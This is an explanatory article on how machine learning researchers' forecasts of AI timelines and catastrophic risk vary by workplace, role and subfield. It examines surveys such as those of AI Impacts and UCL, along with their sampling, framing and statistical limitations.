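# How AI risk and timeline views differ across kinds of machine learning practitioner

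## What "machine learning expert" covers

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Governments, journalists and forecasters regularly ask people who work in it when AI will match human abilities and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The label "AI experts" covers engineers at the companies that train the largest models, professors and their doctoral students, researchers whose job is to keep AI from doing serious harm, and specialists in robotics or medical imaging who may rarely work with a chatbot. These groups often answer differently, but reports of their answers usually treat them as one group.

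Two results show how widely headlines about expert opinion can differ. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a US-based scholarly society, surveyed its community about the future of the field and received 475 responses. It asked whether scaling up current approaches (roughly, using more computation and data with much the same methods) would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability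 to understand or control the resulting systems.

The AAAI respondents and the signatories are mostly different experts. Two thirds of the AAAI respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research of any kind. The signatories work at AI companies, and they addressed a different question more than a year later. One person could hold both views by thinking that scaling alone will fall short and that automated researchers will find whatever is missing.

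### Three ways to divide practitioners

Headlines most often divide experts by workplace. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and the other workplaces are universities, nonprofits and the rest of industry. Which companies count as frontier labs is a matter of choice. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and counted five companies as frontier labs: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They put researchers at other big technology companies under "industry" and kept former lab employees separate from current ones. *Pacing the Frontier* has a looser boundary, since one of its most prominent signatories is chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a company outside those five.

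Machine learning experts differ by role as well as by workplace. A capabilities researcher mainly tries to make AI systems more capable, and a safety researcher mainly tries to stop them causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. The roles overlap, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can serve both aims. Frontier labs employ both kinds of researcher. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, include OpenAI's chief research officer and Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment.

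The remaining division is by subfield, such as computer vision, natural language processing, robotics or learning theory. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that most AI researchers are experts in one branch, which does not make them experts in the others, including AI safety. The same caution applies to safety researchers. In Field's survey of 111 practitioners, they knew standard machine learning concepts slightly less well than their colleagues did.

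Three invented people show how the divisions cut across each other. Marta works at a frontier lab on making language models more capable. Tomas works at a university, where he studies how to keep learning systems under human control. Ines writes computer vision software for a company that makes fruit-sorting machines.

| | Marta | Tomas | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | Frontier lab | University | Ordinary industry |
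| Role | Capabilities | Safety | Product engineering |
| Subfield | Language models | Reinforcement learning | Computer vision |
| Group in a plain industry/academia split | Industry | Academia | Industry |
| Group in Field's survey | Industry | Academic *or* safety | Industry |
| Group under the scheme of Field and colleagues | Frontier lab | Academia | Industry |

Marta's and Ines's jobs have almost nothing in common, but two of the three schemes put them in the same group. An "industry" average therefore depends heavily on how many people like each of them took part. Field's respondents had to choose the one description that best fitted their current work, and "academic researcher" and "AI safety researcher" were separate options. Tomas fits both, but his answers would count toward only one group.

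Real people are even harder to sort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Anton Korinek under both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. It lists Dawn Song under the University of California, Berkeley, but she signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice-president for AI research at Meta.

### Four kinds of question

Researchers who study expert opinion ask at least four questions: when a capability will arrive (or whether present methods can produce it), how likely a catastrophe is, what respondents worry about most, and what people should do. News reports tend to reduce the answers to "experts are worried" or "experts are sceptical".

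*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers and included every kind. It received answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent put a 5% chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The most widespread worry was AI spreading false information, for example through deepfakes, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Although 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, respondents disagreed about the pace of progress, with 35% saying they would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if progress were slower, 39% if it were faster, and 27% if it continued at its current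 speed.

None of these answers can substitute for another. A respondent who thinks a flood of deepfakes is nearly certain and gives extinction a 5% chance could reasonably name either as the bigger worry. Grace and colleagues point out that their question about concern doesn't separate how likely respondents think a scenario is from how bad they think it would be. Many respondents were also both optimistic and alarmed. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

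Groups can likewise disagree on one question and agree on the next. Field asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. On whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, all three groups leaned towards agreement, with safety researchers averaging 4.71, academics 3.95 and industry staff 3.71. A journalist could accurately report the same survey as "AI experts at odds over risk" or "AI experts agree risk deserves attention".

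A person's views on policy are also a poor guide to their forecast. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Someone could comfortably sign that request whether they expect AGI next year or in 2050.

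### Reading the numbers

In this field, a timeline is a person's spread of probability over the dates when some level of AI might arrive. The "50% year" is the date by which that person thinks arrival is as likely as not. It is easy to misread as a prediction that the AI will arrive in that year. The forecast with a 50% year of 2047 also included a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, which was then four years away.

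Grace and colleagues calculated the 50% year for the whole survey by asking each person for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitting a smooth curve through each person's answers, and averaging the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, which need not be a year that anyone had in mind. Suppose one of two respondents was certain that the technology would arrive in 2035 and the other was certain that it would arrive in 2100. The average curve would stay at 50% for the 65 years in between, even though neither respondent expects the technology to arrive during that time.

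How a survey defines advanced AI can change the forecast date more than which experts it asks. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Field told respondents that AGI meant systems better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Grace and colleagues asked instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that did better research than the best scientists but could not wire a house would be AGI by Field's definition but not HLMI. Whether it met OpenAI's definition would depend on how much of the economy's work it could do better than humans.

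Questions that mean nearly the same thing can produce very different dates. Grace and colleagues asked a separate set of respondents about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones ought to fall close together, but the 50% year was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. Some of the gap may have causes other than wording, since only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question came after several others about particular jobs. These details seem unlikely to explain all 69 years.

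The form of the question also affected the forecasts. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away among those who were given years and asked for probabilities. The combined HLMI forecast also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A gap of a decade or two between "lab researchers" in one study and "academics" in another could therefore easily have nothing to do with where they work. The safest comparisons are between groups that answered the same question at the same time.

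The summary figure for a survey on the probability of disaster can depend heavily on whether it is a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. A few very high answers pull the mean up but leave the median where it was. If ten people put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%. Real answers look much like this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites one of the extinction questions from the 2023 survey, which 1,321 researchers answered with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Campaigners and sceptics can therefore each truthfully quote the figure that suits their case, but neither figure shows the spread of answers. On that question, 47% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

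Finally, small groups give imprecise estimates, and the groups of most interest here are often small. If a survey draws people at random and reports the share who agree with something, the usual margin of error is at most about 1 divided by the square root of the number of people, which is 2 percentage points for 2,500 respondents, 10 points for 100, and nearly 40 points for seven. Safety researchers made up about 9% of Field's sample, which would be ten people, but probably only seven of them rated the statements, because every average Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7). If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 on whether the risks are overstated, the group's average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14. There would still be a gap between safety researchers and the other groups, but seven people are too few to show how large it is.

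The same thing happens in better-known studies. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting exercise in which the AI specialists gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. The panel's 59 experts also included specialists in nuclear and biological risk. A survey's total number of respondents can also mislead, because organisers often give each person only some of the questions. In the 2023 survey, 774 of the 2,778 respondents answered the questions used to estimate the date for full automation of labour.

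A larger sample reduces this imprecision but not the disagreement among respondents. The confidence band around the HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to having more respondents, whose individual predictions had not converged. The margin of error also doesn't account for who was invited to take the survey and who didn't respond.

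## Who answers the conference surveys, and how many work at frontier labs

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey is the largest, with 2,778 respondents, and is the source of the 2047 forecast for HLMI.

The organisers choose people based on their publications, regardless of where they work. How much readers can learn from the surveys about frontier labs therefore depends on how many lab employees publish, how many of those reply, and whether anyone can separate their answers from the rest.

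### From a list of papers to 2,778 respondents

The organisers find survey participants through conference papers because machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. In 2016 and 2022 they used NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the team listed everyone who had published at either conference in 2021, left a random half of the names for another group's survey, and contacted about 4,271 people from the other half. The team received 738 responses, a 17% response rate.

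For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 addresses bounced or failed. The remaining 18,459 addresses yielded 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, or about 13% of the original names.

In a pilot, the researchers offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered $50 to everyone. They estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, which makes the pay about $190 an hour. They also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders.

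The 2023 survey's 15% response rate looks ordinary or slightly good compared with similar surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but that analysis predicts only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025 to answer criticisms of the method, reports that a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. However, a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a badly skewed sample.

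Most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which is why the HLMI forecast uses 1,714 people's answers and one of the extinction questions has only 655. Because each smaller group was chosen at random, it should resemble the whole sample. AI Impacts reports that an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and that the figure never fell below 90%, so the small numbers are not a sign that respondents skipped questions they disliked, as some critics have thought.

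In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% (536 of 738) in 2022. AI Impacts' reassurances about drop-outs are based on the 2023 figures and shouldn't be applied to the 2022 survey.

### What respondents believed in 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
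| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The last column shows what people thought in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey. The organisers sum up its results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

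Many respondents in 2023 were seriously worried, which the median doesn't show. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. One question asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist one day and to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 38% put at least 10 points on "extremely bad". At the end of the survey, each person also got one of three direct questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The share who gave this at least a 10% chance was 47% when the question had no further conditions, 41% when it was limited to the next 100 years, and 51% when it named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

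The 51% is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The same thing happened in 2022, when the median was 10% for the question that named the cause and 5% for the general one. AI Impacts suggested that this could be chance, since different people answered each version, or the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a vague one. The question that named the cause got the higher figure again in 2023, with about six times as many answers. That makes chance a little less plausible, although a four-point gap between groups of this size could still be luck.

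The format of the question may matter too. The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome was 9% when respondents divided 100 points among five outcomes and 16.2% when they answered the general extinction question on its own. They may have given catastrophe fewer points in the first format because they had to leave room for the other four outcomes. On the 100-point version, the share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome had fallen from 48% in 2022, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer over the same year.

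Dates were even more sensitive to wording than risks were. Asking for probabilities instead of years produced later dates in all three surveys, and in 2023 it doubled the expected wait for HLMI. The 2023 forecast of 24 years, or 2047, pools 875 people who gave years with 837 who gave probabilities, and it matches neither group's answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the individual curves and combining them also involve judgement calls. "2047" is best read as "around the middle of the century, according to researchers in 2023".

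### Would the people who stayed away have answered differently?

If 38% of the 15% who replied gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% (if no non-respondents agreed with them) to 91% (if all non-respondents did). Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires other evidence.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It also named some of the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed more before deciding whether to take part. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 left in protest, they would be few compared with the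 2,778 who stayed.

Grace and colleagues also used public information to guess the gender, region, career stage, citation count and type of employer of 369 randomly chosen respondents and 589 randomly chosen non-respondents. Women were about two thirds as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women also gave less extreme forecasts in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of either group, so the effect on the totals is small. People in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and AI Impacts infers that a fully representative survey would have produced earlier dates and somewhat higher risk estimates.

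Checks of this kind can only catch a bias that follows gender, geography or career, and a researcher who worries about extinction may have the same CV as one who thinks the idea is silly. It is more useful to check respondents' interest in the subject. When AI Impacts excluded everyone who had given even moderate thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or similar was still 5%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey to warn about it, so this is good evidence that campaigners didn't create the 5% median. It is weaker support for the 38% to 51%, because a modest surplus of worried people could raise those shares without moving the median.

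AI Impacts acknowledges that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, and says a few people wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of advanced AI were a particular interest of theirs, so safety researchers make up roughly a tenth of respondents at most.

Sceptics of AI progress can also opt out of surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. They might well give early dates, whatever they think about risk. Other researchers stay away because they object to the survey itself. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them said they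 wanted to prevent consequences they expected from research like this. This shows that the motive exists, but twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common it is.

### Complaints about the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

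The objection is fair for one of the four risk questions, which asked respondents to divide 100 points among possible outcomes of HLMI. A respondent who thought HLMI impossible would still have had to say how it would turn out. The three direct extinction questions contain no such assumption, and all three produced higher shares of worried respondents than the 100-point question. Everyone answered the 100-point question first, so its assumption may have influenced their later answers, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. The question about dates doesn't presuppose HLMI either. Respondents could write "never", and Grace and colleagues kept those answers by entering them as 100 million years.

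Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the organisers had asked people to speculate about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague talk distracts from urgent existing problems. AI Impacts largely agrees with him on the first point. Its FAQ lists as one of the survey's main weaknesses that nobody knows what respondents pictured when they gave a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes. Some wrote in about disasters other than extinction, and reports that shorten the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

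Van Erven's second point applies less well to the questionnaire. The organisers asked 1,345 people about eleven worrying scenarios, including biased hiring systems and worsening inequality. Half of all respondents got questions about everyday harms before they saw any mention of extinction. Journalists could choose from all the results, and the January 2024 headlines were about the 5% figure.

Another complaint, made by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, is that the organisers left out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. Grace and colleagues show that adding four venues in 2023 made almost no difference to the predicted date for HLMI, which differed by about three months between authors from the two original conferences and authors from the other four. But all six are general AI and machine learning venues, and people who study discrimination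 or surveillance might well rank the dangers differently.

Mitchell ignored her invitation to take the survey, as she does most requests for work from strangers, and suspected that busy senior people would do the same and leave it to their juniors. Authors with at least 1,000 citations did respond less often, at 69% of the overall rate. This seems to have had little effect on the risk estimates. The share giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome was 58% among all respondents, 59% among those with 1,000 or more citations and 56% among those with 10,000 or more. It was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

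Scientific American also reported concern that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human survival. AI Impacts replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular donor. It adds that it would be strange to spend around $100,000 paying respondents in order to reduce bias and then reintroduce it. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of rigging, but it doesn't settle the milder worry that people who think a lot about extinction will write more questions about it.

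Dietterich's broadest criticism was that respondents were guessing. They hadn't done a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Grace and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack forecasting skill, and they treat the large framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some other rare events.

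AI Impacts doubts that its respondents were so confused. Someone who meant one in a million would probably have typed 0 or 1 rather than 5. Its main defence of the survey is that governments have to act on somebody's guesses, and that for years people had said no one who worked in AI was worried about extinction. The survey showed that this was false. Its results support that conclusion much better than they support a claim that the risk *is* 5%.

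### Industry staff and frontier-lab staff

Grace and colleagues found that respondents differed most from non-respondents in where they worked. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If, for illustration, 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, then about 18% of respondents did, and about 10% of industry staff replied, compared with 17% of everybody else. The true figures could be quite different, because the journal paper doesn't report what share of respondents worked in industry.

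The survey has no category for frontier labs. Grace and colleagues compare workplaces by splitting respondents into industry and academia, and the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both groups. A researcher at Google DeepMind and a data scientist at a supermarket chain would both count as industry. Outsiders can't easily separate them, because the organisers anonymised the answers they released. AI Impacts thanks more than 200 of the 2022 respondents by name but doesn't list their employers, and even someone who looked them all up couldn't match the names to answers.

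Many lab employees never receive an invitation, because the organisers work from a list of published authors, which leaves out people who build AI without writing papers. Tomas, the invented university researcher, would very likely be on the list, while Ines, who programs fruit-sorting machines, very likely wouldn't. Marta, who works on language models at a frontier lab, would be on it only if she had co-written a paper at one of six venues in 2022. Some engineers are invited because the organisers contact every author they can reach, and a large lab's paper may have dozens. People who run the computing clusters or prepare the training data for an unpublished model don't receive an invitation for that work.

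Researchers may also have changed jobs between publication and the survey. Someone who published as a doctoral student in 2022 could have answered as an OpenAI employee in October 2023, if the invitation reached them. University addresses often stop working when people leave, so the 8% of messages that failed may have included a fair number to people who had recently moved to a company.

Secrecy would make the problem worse, because researchers whose papers a lab keeps internal are left off the next survey's list unless they have published something else. Many participants in Field and colleagues' interviews expected frontier labs to keep their most capable models internal. If labs also keep more of the research behind those models internal, conference surveys will cover their staff less well.

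If only a small share of the respondents worked at frontier labs, the survey can estimate their views only roughly. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 2,778 respondents, or 139 people, worked at these labs. About 62% of the sample gave usable answers to the question about the date of HLMI, so roughly 86 lab employees would have answered it. With 86 people, the margin of error on the share expecting HLMI before 2040 could be nearly 11 percentage points. Several other questions went to fewer people, so their margins would probably be wider.

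| Question | Answers in 2023 | Lab staff, if 5% | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome of HLMI | 2,704 | 135 | 8 points |
| Date of HLMI | 1,714 | 86 | 11 points |
| Extinction, general wording | 1,321 | 66 | 12 points |
| Date of full automation of labour | 774 | 39 | 16 points |
| Extinction through loss of control | 661 | 33 | 17 points |

Suppose that lab staff make up 5% of the sample, and that 60% of them and 35% of everyone else gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The figure for the whole sample would be 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 35%, or about 36%. A reader who saw only "36% of AI researchers" could not tell that most of the lab staff were in that group. The lab staff's answers would also have little effect on the total, which would be 33% if none of them had given 10% or more and 38% if all of them had.

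Gaps of this size do occur between a lab's staff and other people. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, compared the company's employees with US adults. It found that 91% of the employees and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If one in twenty people in the public sample had been Anthropic employees, the public figure would have been 42%. The study compared staff with the general public, so it can't show how far they differ from academics in the same field.

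If lab employees made up 5% of the sample, the AI Impacts surveys would include enough of them to detect a difference as large as 25 points. A difference of that size would be well outside the margin of error on the long-run outcome question, and probably detectable even among the 33 people in the bottom row of the table. The organisers would only need to ask respondents whether they work at a frontier lab. Some might hesitate to answer, because a lab employee with an unusual specialism is easier to identify than an anonymous author. The surveys would also still miss the people most cautious about talking to outsiders.

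## Industry and academic researchers in large surveys

In two of the largest surveys of AI researchers, those at companies and those at universities gave similar answers. Industry staff were slightly more hopeful about the long run and more likely to say that the public worries too much, but the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% in both groups. There are good reasons to expect more disagreement, since company staff may see new systems earlier and many of them have a financial stake in the technology's success.

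### Long-run outcomes and dates

Grace and colleagues published median answers from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, grouped by whether respondents worked in industry or academia and by where they took their first degree.

| Median answer in 2023 | Industry | Academia | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good outcome | 12.75% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
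| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar, asked directly | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The first five rows come from the 100-point question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI. The columns don't add up to 100 because each figure is a separate median.

Industry and academia differ only on the two good outcomes, and not by much. People usually answer in round numbers, so the industry median of 12.75% is probably the midpoint between two neighbouring answers, such as 10.5% and 15%. One more industry respondent could have moved it to either. Grace and colleagues give no margin of error or significance test for these medians.

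The matching 5% medians are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because so many people answer exactly 5%. If a fifth of each group gave that answer, 45% of one group could answer lower and 35% higher, while 31% of the other could answer lower and 49% higher. Both medians would be 5%, even though many more people in the second group were worried. The share of each group that gave at least a 10% chance would be more informative, but the paper breaks that figure down by other characteristics, not by workplace.

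Grace and colleagues don't give separate HLMI dates for industry and academia either. They checked whether several characteristics, including type of employer, were associated with different expectations about when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out. Most showed no statistically significant link, and the only exceptions they name are gender and region.

That check could have missed a moderate difference between workplaces. The team looked up employers for a random sample of only 369 respondents, and some of them gave no usable HLMI date. A similar comparison by citation count uses 229 forecasts. If the workplace comparison had the same number, with perhaps 41 people from industry and 188 from elsewhere, the share expecting HLMI by 2040 would have had to differ by about 17 percentage points to be significant, so a 10-point gap would probably have gone unnoticed.

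### Where respondents studied

The difference between regions is much clearer. The 624 respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They also expected it significantly sooner than respondents who had studied in North America. AI Impacts found the same thing in 2016 and 2022, and chance is very unlikely to produce the same result three times.

The 11-year regional gap is smaller than the 17-year gap between people who answered with years and people who answered with probabilities, and slightly smaller than the 13 years by which the whole forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The question format can't explain the regional gap, though, because the organisers assigned the formats at random.

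The regional pattern is less consistent for risk. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% when asked directly about extinction, twice the figure for North America and Europe. When they divided 100 points among five outcomes, their median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as everyone else's, and they gave more points to the good outcomes than the North American group did. Perhaps they expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad, but medians that jump between round numbers are weak evidence for that.

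These groups are based on where people studied, which may not be where they work now. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing and now works for a company in California is in both the Asian group and the industry group. If a larger share of industry staff than academics studied in Asia, that could explain some of industry's extra optimism. Checking this would require comparing industry staff and academics from the same region, which Grace and colleagues don't do.

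Two tables in their demographic appendix also conflict, so readers should be cautious about its finer details. In one, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so the group's median must be above 10%. The other, which compares industry and academia, gives a median of 5% for people who had "thought more". Unless the two tables define the group differently, at least one of them is wrong.

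Researchers' opinions have shifted more over time than they differ between workplaces. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome from HLMI and 2% to an extremely bad one. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both 2022 and 2023, a drop several times the difference between industry and academia.

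A survey of academics alone gives no sign that they are unusually pessimistic about AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab poll in which 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which also included industry researchers, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The questions are too different for an exact comparison.

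### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers about their values, worries and sense of responsibility instead of asking for forecasts. They argue that surveys like those of AI Impacts treat researchers as if they had special access to the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

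The team took names from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. It chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies and government use it too. The team collected the names of 165,226 authors from papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language), then emailed a random 99,516 of them. The list included people from other sciences who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI, so it was broader than the AI Impacts list.

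The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and participants were not paid. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 people who started. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the final analysis covers 4,260, about 4% of the people invited. This explains the lower rate AI Impacts gives for the same survey. The team first published results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and the 2026 paper focuses on risks and worries.

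About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The other 23% worked in industry or the public sector, so the survey included at most about 980 company researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection, since people who enjoy questions about the social side of AI were probably more likely to reply. Self-selection could matter more here than in the AI Impacts survey, because this survey didn't pay respondents and had a lower response rate.

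The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which the team defined as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3.4%, or roughly 126 people.

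The 3% figure for existential risk depends on how the team drew the categories. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want and remain under human control. Separate categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One person in the "safety" category wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready". Together, the five categories account for at most 12% of answers, because some answers may appear in more than one. Existential risk would still be a minority concern on this broadest count, though possibly about four times as common.

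Workplace made little difference to that result. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the 3% figure was consistent across academia and industry. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread beyond Silicon Valley. O'Donovan and colleagues found larger differences on other worries:

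| Answer | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% |
| Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Most worried about the environment | 0% | 2% |
| Most worried about existential risk | about 3% | about 3% |
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 43% | 47% |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. With 51 categories, two groups with exactly the same worries would still show two or three "significant" differences at the usual threshold. The gap on hype looks too large to be chance, but the two-point gap on jobs is about as big as chance could produce with groups of this size.

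Company researchers were also more likely than academics to think that the public worries too much about AI's dangers, which is the clearest sign in the survey that they take a more relaxed view. But similar shares of both groups said that most people don't understand the potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between industry and academic researchers' views on training data. About a quarter of all the researchers would let companies train on any publicly available data, and the share in industry was 25%. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) gave a different impression by contrasting the industry figure with 20% of the UK public. Much of that gap comes from "don't know" answers, which 25% of the public gave compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding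 those answers, the figures are about 27% for the public and 26% for industry.

O'Donovan and colleagues break down views on how fast AI should advance by respondents' beliefs about AGI, not by their workplace. Overall, 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40% did not, according to Tech Brew. Half (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to favour the fastest possible development.

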